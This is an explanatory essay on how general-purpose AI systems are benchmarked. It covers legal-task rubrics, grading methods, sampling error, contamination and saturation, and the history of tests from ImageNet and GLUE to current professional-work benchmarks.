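# Benchmarking General-Purpose AI Across Human Domains: Validity, Coverage and the Growing Scope of Tests

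## What an AI benchmark is and what a score reports

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers, developers and buyers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, liken a benchmark to a standardized test, because every system gets the same items and is scored by the same rule, so the results can be compared. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots and similar tools. They describe a benchmark as a task paired with a metric, which together stand in for a phenomenon that the benchmark's makers want to know about. In the GSM8K benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical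 reasoning.

Professional tasks are not as easy to set and mark as word problems, yet people now use general-purpose AI systems (those that users can apply to many kinds of work) to draft contracts and analyse accounts. A legal memo illustrates how the parts of a benchmark change when the task is professional work.

### One legal task, from instruction to score

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released a benchmark of 1,250 legal tasks in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one task, which concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The instruction is a short note of the kind a partner sends to an associate. The system must find the change-of-control provisions in the deal files. These are contract terms that take effect when a party gets a new owner and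 may, for example, let the other side end the contract. The system must then assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The files include eight important contracts along with other papers that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, and the system must work out which are relevant.

A language model cannot open a folder by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and limits during a test. The testing company Vals AI runs the benchmark on Harvey's harness, with some fixes of its own. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) describes a setup in which the model has six tools for reading, writing, editing, finding and searching files and for running commands. The model also has ready-made instructions for handling Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents, but no internet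 access. With these tools it works as an agent, an AI system that acts in steps, and the finished memo is its response.

Lawyers wrote the task's grading rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model can use to mark open-ended work. It has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's makers planted in the files. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the memo reports that one exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after the sale. Others require the memo to total the financial exposure, or to reconcile definitions of "change of control" that differ between contracts. In Vals AI's runs, two other language models mark each criterion pass or fail. The task counts as passed only if every criterion passes. Grupen and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a report that catches eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of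 the deal or surface after it closes.

Finally, Vals AI calculates the share of tasks that each judge passed and publishes the mean of the two shares. On November 19, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the list with 27.08% on 120 tasks, or 65 passes out of 240 verdicts. The model passed 96.30% of the individual criteria.

Both figures are correct, but either one alone would give a reader a very different picture of the same memos. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If a model failed criteria at random 3.7% of the time, it would meet all 60 in only about one task in ten. Gemini 4 Argon did better than that, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in some tasks. Still, the gap between 96% and 27% comes almost entirely from Harvey's decision to give no partial credit.

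A score also depends on the conditions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers Harvey's 120 private tasks with a different harness, three judges and an extra rule. Under that rule, a memo scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an unfounded statement that would mislead its reader on a point of substance. On Vals AI's list, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scores 23.33% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 16.25%. On Artificial Analysis' list the order is reversed, with Muse Wonder Full at 13.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.0%. The hallucination rule probably explains much of the reversal, since Artificial Analysis counted 0.62 material hallucinations per task in Muse Wonder Full's work and 0.06 in GPT-6.2 Astra's. Some conditions have nothing to do with law. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes the first version of this test, in which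 a memo had to have exactly the specified file name, whereas Harvey's own version accepts a near match.

Neither list is wrong, and evaluators have no settled standard for choosing between them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

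### Kinds of grader

The oldest and cheapest alternative to a rubric is to check a response against an exact answer. *Ready Jurist One* (2025), a test of legal agents, scores each response to a yes-or-no question 1 if it matches the correct answer, 0.5 if it is conditionally acceptable and 0 if it is wrong. Where the correct answer is a provision of a statute, the response earns the point by citing that provision. The answer or outcome against which a grader judges a response is called the ground truth. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, at least as part of the scoring. It suits questions with a short answer that experts agree on, so it would not work for grading a deal memo.

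An automatic check evaluates what an agent did instead of what it wrote. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a benchmark of 516 support tasks in settings such as car insurance and hotel booking. When the agent has finished, a program compares the company's records with the correct final state. This method is fast and does not depend on a judge's taste, but it fails an agent that makes the right decision and records it in a nonstandard form.

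Graders can also compare the system's work with a person's. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), graders marked two scripts answering the 2023 examination for Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in India's Supreme Court. One script was by an AI system and the other by a top-scoring candidate. The graders applied the examination's usual standard without knowing which was which. This is close to how a profession judges its own members, but an expert has to mark every script. Only 13.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used human ratings.

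Test-makers use model judges, like those that mark the deal memo, to try to get expert-style grading at machine cost. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check such judges against human graders on a representative sample. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It also warns that automating grading can lead test-makers to test abilities that a machine can score easily instead of the ones they care about.

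The ground truth may be faulty, whatever the grader. Harvey had to remove 17 unsolvable criteria from its private tasks and replace a source document that did not match its task. Under all-or-nothing grading, no system can pass a task that has even one unsolvable criterion. The 17 criteria could therefore have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass, or 14% of the available marks.

### From a score to a claim

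The 27.08% is the share of 120 particular tasks that one model passed, with certain tools and certain judges. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the system is good at law. Drawing that conclusion from the result takes two steps, which need different kinds of support.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Statistical methods can estimate generalized accuracy from benchmark results if the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample from that universe.

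The other step is to infer an ability from performance on similar tasks, and no formula helps with this. Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on the quality of benchmarks, gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported a score of 87% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Readers might take the same score as proof of graduate-level reasoning, as a sign that the model can write a research paper, or as a sign that it can help with high school homework. Reuel doubts that the score supports even Anthropic's own label, since the questions cover only three subjects and may not require reasoning.

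Harvey's benchmark has a similar limit, though it is based on far more realistic work. It covers 24 practice areas, while large firms have hundreds of distinct practices, and Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of task within the 24 are missing. The agent also works from a closed set of documents, so a system could pass every task without questioning a client or negotiating with the other side. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and adding more items of the same kind does not solve it.

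### Sampling error

Even the modest step, from these items to similar ones, carries an error that anyone can calculate. Suppose a system gets 140 of 200 items right, a score of 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of the score as

√( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. A rival that scores 74% may be no better. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many items.

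The same formula gives Gemini 4 Argon's result on 120 legal tasks an interval of roughly 19% to 35%. The next seven models on Vals AI's list all score within that interval, but this does not mean the eight models are equal. When two models are tested on the same items, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each item. This removes much of the noise, because the same items are hard for most systems. Some of the gaps on the list may remain after this analysis, but the published averages alone are not enough to tell which.

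A score is less certain when its test items are related. DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may lose several marks at once. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. The criteria behind the 96.30% figure are related in the same way, since misreading one contract can make a memo fail several of them. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

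### Contamination and saturation

These calculations assume that the items are new to the system. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Harvey's benchmark is clearly at risk because anyone can download its public tasks with their rubrics, and Harvey encourages developers to train on the criteria. The public set has grown since the launch, and Mercor's *Harvey LAB* counts 1,749 tasks in it. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis therefore score models on held-out tasks, which the test's owner keeps private so that developers cannot train systems on them. NIST (2026) has gone further with a testing programme in which developers submit their models to a sealed environment and never see the data.

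Real improvement in AI systems can also make a benchmark less informative. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. Systems can approach saturation quickly. In November 2024 the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Within months, as Grey and Segerie recount, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. A test can also be too hard to be informative. When Artificial Analysis first ran the legal tasks in July 2026, 13 of 28 models passed none of them, so the headline score could not distinguish among those 13.

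### Why a chess program is easier to test

A program built for one task can face all of these difficulties too, including a contaminated test or a small sample, but it is clear what to test. A chess program exists to win at chess, so its makers can have it play against opponents. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this peer confrontation. Chess players long ago worked out how to turn the results into a number, the Elo rating, which depends on a player's wins and losses and the strength of the opponents. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, states the condition that makes this kind of test legitimate: performance on a task is the right measure of success if and only if handling that task is the system's end goal.

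A general-purpose system has no such end goal. One user wants a merger memo, the next a lesson plan or a repaired database. Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance shows exactly where this causes trouble:

score = Σ p(μ) × R(μ).

Here μ is a task, R(μ) is the system's expected result on it, and p(μ) is its weight. The sum covers all the tasks in the test. Chess supplies the tasks for a chess program, but somebody has to choose both the tasks and the weights for a general-purpose system, and that choice can decide the result. A system that passes 30% of legal tasks and 80% of programming tasks scores 55% if the two fields count equally and 75% if programming counts nine times as much as law. Both averages are calculated correctly, and nothing about the system determines which one is right.

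Hernández-Orallo answered that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and general ones on abilities, which might predict performance on work that no test contains. Test-makers have since tested both abilities and tasks, and their benchmarks now extend to many domains, or fields of human activity, beyond law. This leaves three questions open. Why does the scope of testing, the range of domains and kinds of task that tests try to reach, keep growing? What would make such a broad test valid? And how much coverage is enough? Coverage here means the share of a stated list of tasks, skills or risks that the tests reach, and someone has to decide what goes on that list.

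## How tests grew from single tasks to whole jobs

Tests can grow in scope by covering more subjects, setting longer tasks, allowing more open-ended answers, or putting the system in more realistic surroundings, with files and software instead of a printed question.

A test can grow in one of these directions without growing in the others. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In one of its law questions, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The system picks one of four statements about whether he can recover damages. Harvey's memo on the Crestview purchase also tests law, so it adds no subject. But the work takes far longer, many different memos could pass, and the system has to find the facts in a folder of deal papers.

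Difficulty is a separate matter. GPQA, the science test that Reuel discusses, is much harder than MMLU and covers three subjects instead of 57.

### Chess and photographs

Chess tests are very narrow in scope. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and judging the result required no rubric. Some later game tests came closer to human affairs. In 2022, for example, Meta's CICERO negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy.

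The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, also tested a single task, naming the object in a photograph. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image and was counted wrong only if all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winner's error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track.

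The human error rate used for comparison with these numbers was 5.1%, and it came from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), that annotator learned to recognise many of the categories and then labelled 1,500 test images. A second annotator labelled 258 images and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the first person's images wrong, which was worse than that person did, and 5.8% of the second's, about half that person's error rate. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below 5.1%, an error of 4.94%. The paper warns that this does not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Part of the program's advantage came from distinctions that few people ever learn, such as those between the 120 kinds of dog among the categories.

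### From sentences to school subjects

Language researchers wanted a broader test because most of their programs did one job each and failed on unfamiliar text. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks into a single score to reward systems that could share knowledge across tasks. A system had to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was positive, and whether one sentence followed from another.

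Models overtook non-expert humans on GLUE in about a year. An early system scored 66.5 and the humans 87.1, but by July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a replacement. The same paper reports that models still did much worse than humans on GLUE's diagnostic set, a collection of hand-made sentence pairs for finding errors in logic and word meaning. On a scale where 0 is guessing, humans averaged 0.80 and the models only 0.42. Yet the field had come to treat GLUE's main score as a general marker of progress, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts.

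SuperGLUE was harder than GLUE, but not much broader. It kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six from an open call that drew about 30 proposals. Some tasks now involved whole paragraphs. The designers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do, so they excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. The best system they tested at the start scored 71.5, against a human estimate of 89.8. They expected the gap to be hard to close, but it closed in about a year. They also faced the weighting problem in Hernández-Orallo's formula, and counted all eight tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently.

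MMLU tested the specialized knowledge that SuperGLUE had left out. Language models had by then trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books, but no existing test measured how much law or medicine they had learned. Students gathered 15,908 questions, ranging from elementary school to professional level, from free sources that included practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice instead of open-ended questions because free-form text had no standard measure of quality.

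When the test was released, GPT-3 got 43.9% of the questions right, and a smaller model trained on question answering got 48.9%. Random guessing would get 25%, and crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where those were available and educated guesses where they weren't.

Forecasters expected the best model to score 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for the model Chinchilla more than a year before that date. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. By January 2025 the leading models had passed 90%, and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

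### Two attempts at breadth

BIG-bench, released in 2022, let anyone submit a task and grew to more than 200 tasks. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that this approach was needed because existing tests were narrow and mostly covered things language models could already do, so they could not reveal abilities nobody had thought to look for. Early models did poorly compared with expert humans. OpenAI later found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data and, because of this contamination, left the benchmark out of the model's published results.

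*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) first maps what one might want to test, then marks which parts of the map the benchmark covers. Each scenario combines a task, a domain and a language. The first version had 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, which form a grid of 112 possible pairs, and the researchers measured 98 of them, or 87.5%. That is a high share of HELM's own grid, but it doesn't show how much of people's actual use the grid covers. Still, readers can see the gaps, which is impossible with a collection of submitted tasks.

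HELM launched with 26 targeted scenarios in addition to its core ones, for a total of 42. The full suite takes a lot of computing to run, so *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) uses a light version with ten scenarios. The ten include MMLU and GSM8K, so saturation in those two tests also affects the light version.

### Exams written for people

For GPT-4, OpenAI turned to tests that already had millions of human results. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores on 34 exams and similar tests, from school biology to wine theory for sommeliers. The best-known result is 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam for lawyers, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile.

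That rank depended heavily on who was in the comparison. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a re-analysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of those who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts alone, it fell to the 15th percentile of that second group. GPT-4 also did worse on writing in OpenAI's own table, where it reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination but only the 54th on the writing section. Its grade in school-level English literature was 2 out of 5. In 2023, performance therefore dropped when answers were open-ended, even within a single exam.

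Before following that lead, test-makers made the closed questions harder. GPQA's 448 questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Skilled non-experts spent over 30 minutes on each with the internet open and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, and GPT-4 got 39%. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The usual comparison with the experts' 65% overstates the models' advantage, because the makers of Diamond kept only questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly. Diamond is still saturated, and Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page and no longer runs the test on new models.

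*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combined this level of difficulty with MMLU's breadth. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors who competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question is about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Contributors tried each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition, and expert reviewers narrowed them down further.

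Models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam at its release, partly because the filter had removed questions they could answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for that model with tools. The best result in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* in August was 55.5%, for the earlier Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions without images. Phan and colleagues had said in advance that a high score would show expert performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself show that a system could do research.

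### Software and computers

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes classic reasoning tests as text-only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in hours, and hard enough that experts still outperform AI. It considers this design obsolete and advises test-makers to give up at least one of these features.

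Tasks were easiest to lengthen in software, because programmers already write automatic tests for their code. In SWE-bench (2023), an agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and has to change the code until the project's tests pass. When the benchmark was released, the best model fixed about 2% of its 2,294 bugs. On a later, human-checked subset of 500, Claude Fable 5 fixed 95.0%, according to Agentpedia. It also solved about 80% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

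OSWorld tests agents on an ordinary desktop computer, using windows and menus. In 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best agent about 12%. Anthropic now lists 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a newer version, and marks the figure as partial. The human result is from the original tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

| Test | Size | Reference human | Early score | Standing |
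|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge, 2010 | 1,000 categories | One trained annotator: 5.1% error | 28.2% error | Retired after 2017 at 2.25% error |
| GLUE, 2018 | 9 tasks | Non-experts: 87.1 | 66.5 | Above the human figure since 2019 |
| SuperGLUE, 2019 | 8 tasks | Mostly crowd workers: 89.8 | 71.5 | Human level after about a year |
| MMLU, 2020 | 15,908 questions | Experts, estimated: 89.8% | 48.9% | Above 90% by January 2025 |
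| BIG-bench, 2022 | Over 200 tasks | Experts | Well below experts | Partly in GPT-4's training data |
| HELM, 2022 | 42 scenarios, 16 of them core | None; compares models | Varies by scenario | Light version of 10 scenarios |
| Exams for GPT-4, 2023 | 34 exams and tests | People who sat them | Bar exam: 298 of 400 | Rank disputed |
| GPQA, 2023 | 448 questions | Experts: 65% | 39% | 96.3% on the Diamond subset |
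| SWE-bench, 2023 | 2,294 faults | Engineers who made the original fixes | About 2% | 95.0% on 500 checked faults |
| OSWorld, 2024 | 369 tasks | Computer users: about 72% | About 12% | 89.3% on part of version 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | 2,500 questions | Contributors, each on their own questions | 2.7% to 13.4% | 74.2% with tools |

### Documents, workflows and a café

Software tests that pass or fail serve as a kind of answer key for coding agents' work. Many of the newest benchmarks ask for professional documents, which have no such key. They include Harvey's legal tasks, OpenAI's GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from freelancing platforms. In AA-Briefcase, a private test from Artificial Analysis, agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

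On AA-Briefcase, a model's rank can depend on the scoring method. Anthropic's launch table reports each model's share of rubric points and its Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric (66.1% to 61.2%) but lower on Elo (1785 to 1800). This reversal can't happen on a multiple-choice exam, where the answer key determines every mark.

Researchers have also come to disagree about which subjects to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, finance and materials science. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they think a test of the most advanced models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, and that a field's economic size is a poor guide to this. Their reasoning makes sense for tracking the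 most advanced models, but the resulting test would not help a town clerk decide whether to buy AI software.

Other tests simulate an organisation's working environment instead of a single document. In AutomationBench, agents work across simulated business applications. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, they lose credit for breaking rules. In Anthropic's table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. Some experiments take place in the real world. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions Andon Café, a café that an AI agent owns and operates.

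### Mathematics beyond the answer key

Mathematics tests stayed on nearly the same subject, so it is easy to see what happens when systems surpass the people who write the answers. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, helped somewhat by having trained on part of the benchmark's training set. It scored only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a competition for high school students, which placed it between the 6th and 12th percentiles.

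Two years later the contest used to test AI was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. In 2025 official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the human ones. Epoch AI notes that this was unusual for a benchmark. The olympiad had spent decades refining its way of grading proofs, so the test-makers did not have to invent one.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, whereas olympiad problems and the research-level problems of the original FrontierMath have known solutions. A program can check a proposed solution, so answers can still be graded as right or wrong without a human answer to compare them with. A percentage score is less useful on this test, because solving even one problem is a result in its own right. Epoch AI selects problems that seem likely to need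 a new idea, so that every solution is worth reading.

AI systems have since gone well beyond problems chosen for a benchmark. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the generalized hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. There are no human scores to compare with these results.

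Few fields have a tool like Lean, which can confirm a mathematical proof even if no person could have found it. There is no equivalent check for whether a merger memo gives sound advice. Outside mathematics and parts of programming, tests of harder work have gone back to relying on human judgement, or on models that imitate it.

### An employer's standard

The criterion for success has therefore changed in kind. On MMLU, a response is correct if it matches the right letter. FrontierCode, a recent programming benchmark, requires code that the maintainers of a real project would merge, so working code can fail if it is clumsy or hard to maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on version 2.0 of the test. Epoch AI proposes going further by submitting AI work to venues where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and short-story contests.

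An employer can also try the system on the work at hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, although two of them hold the top two places on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is a small research group with its own tastes, and an insurer or a hospital might reach a different conclusion. But managers judge employees on probation in a similar way, and none of the exam scores in the table above would have predicted this result.

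Managers also expect easy work to be done correctly every time, but most benchmarks do not measure this. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, grouped into families of four close variants. One task, for example, is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family.

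## Why the scope of testing keeps growing

Tests have spread from film reviews and photographs to legal memos and a café. The usual explanation is easiest to examine as an argument with four premises:

1. Tests wear out, because the best systems soon saturate them.
2. People put general-purpose systems to uses that no fixed list of tasks anticipates.
3. High scores have run ahead of visible economic effects.
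4. Buyers, regulators and developers keep asking new questions of the results.

Test-makers therefore keep moving into new domains and new kinds of task.

Each premise has some evidence, but even a true premise may give little support to the conclusion. When a test wears out, that is a reason to build a new one, but not necessarily a broader one. SuperGLUE, for example, was harder than GLUE but not much broader.

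### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks and looked for its causes among 14 properties, including a benchmark's age, size and answer format, and the kind of people who wrote its items. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that models seem able to reach. If the top models' scores are indistinguishable but still low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models' scores may differ again. They leave human performance out of the definition because models can pass the human score and still differ from one another.

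Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in the scores:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error much as Miller does, but they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%, the index is 0.93 on a benchmark of 200 items, which they class as very high saturation, and 0.59 on a benchmark of 10,000 items, which is moderate.

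By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed the benchmarks' properties together.

The figure of nearly half is less reliable than it looks. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the index's five bands, although their ranking hardly changed. The formula itself produces part of the effect of size, as the example with 200 and 10,000 items shows. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated even if the leading models have all stalled at the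 same level without mastering it.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, while keeping the test data private made no measurable difference. The result on experts is tentative, since crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older and the study could not fully separate the two effects. The result on privacy rests on only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones, which is too few to show that privacy doesn't help. It is still plausible, because keeping a test private protects it from contamination but doesn't stop systems from getting better at the task.

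Open-ended benchmarks were also no less saturated than those with closed answers, which suggests that replacing multiple-choice questions with written work may not alone keep a test from saturating.

As existing tests wear out, test-makers have broadened the scope of new ones, mostly because they have to give up some part of the classic format. One option is to add pictures. Staff at Epoch AI laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step that first uses each part, and the top models scored around 40%.

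Another option is to stay in one domain and make the tasks bigger. On a podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a runnable copy, without seeing the source code. The program can be a ten-line utility or, in principle, a system with tens of millions of lines. Adamczewski expected the benchmark to be very hard, yet models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. Larger programs may still keep MirrorCode difficult for years without adding a new subject. Saturation therefore explains why new tests keep appearing, but it explains why tests get broader only where harder versions of the old ones have run out.

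### Training toward the test

Benchmarks can also become less useful because developers train toward them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "benchmaxxing", a developer trains a model on material that resembles a benchmark, such as similar tasks in the same format. In "benchleaking", a newer name for contamination, the training data includes the test items themselves.

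The paper's evidence of leaking comes from base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next items in the test, in order and word for word, including the original's misspelling of "example". It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, together with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

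The researchers then rescored four models on 20 benchmarks and marked every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. This penalty is probably too harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those problems without seeing them first. Leaked questions also don't prove that developers trained on them deliberately. Heiner, of the data company Surge, points out in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that public test questions will get into large training sets unless developers work to keep them out.

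Benchmaxxing is harder to prove because training on material similar to a test can also teach a real skill. One check is to change familiar tasks slightly. When the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks were changed, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, but a programmer who understood the originals should be able to follow a rule about lowercase filenames.

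A more direct check is to train models for one test and try them on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports 18 comparisons in which models tuned for one programming benchmark were tested on another. Scores rose in five and fell in 13. Speech recognition has a similar problem. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that many of the highest-scoring models tend to reproduce a benchmark's official transcript even where the audio contradicts it.

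### A private extension of GDPval

If developers train toward public tests, scores should drop on new tasks of the same kind. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks and sells expert-written tasks, has written a private extension of OpenAI's GDPval. Mercor published these scores for five models:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extension | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
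| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the extension. Most of the other changes in rank mean little, because the other four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks.

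This pattern would result if developers had trained Fable 5 less toward the public tasks than other models. But the new tasks may also be harder. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a November 2026 list, counts 213 public tasks and 132 new ones. On the new tasks, it reports 75.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both about 13 points above Opus 5. On the public tasks, they score 88.3% and 85.9%, barely higher than Opus 5's 85.6%. These results would be expected if models had nearly saturated the public tasks but still had room to improve on the new ones.

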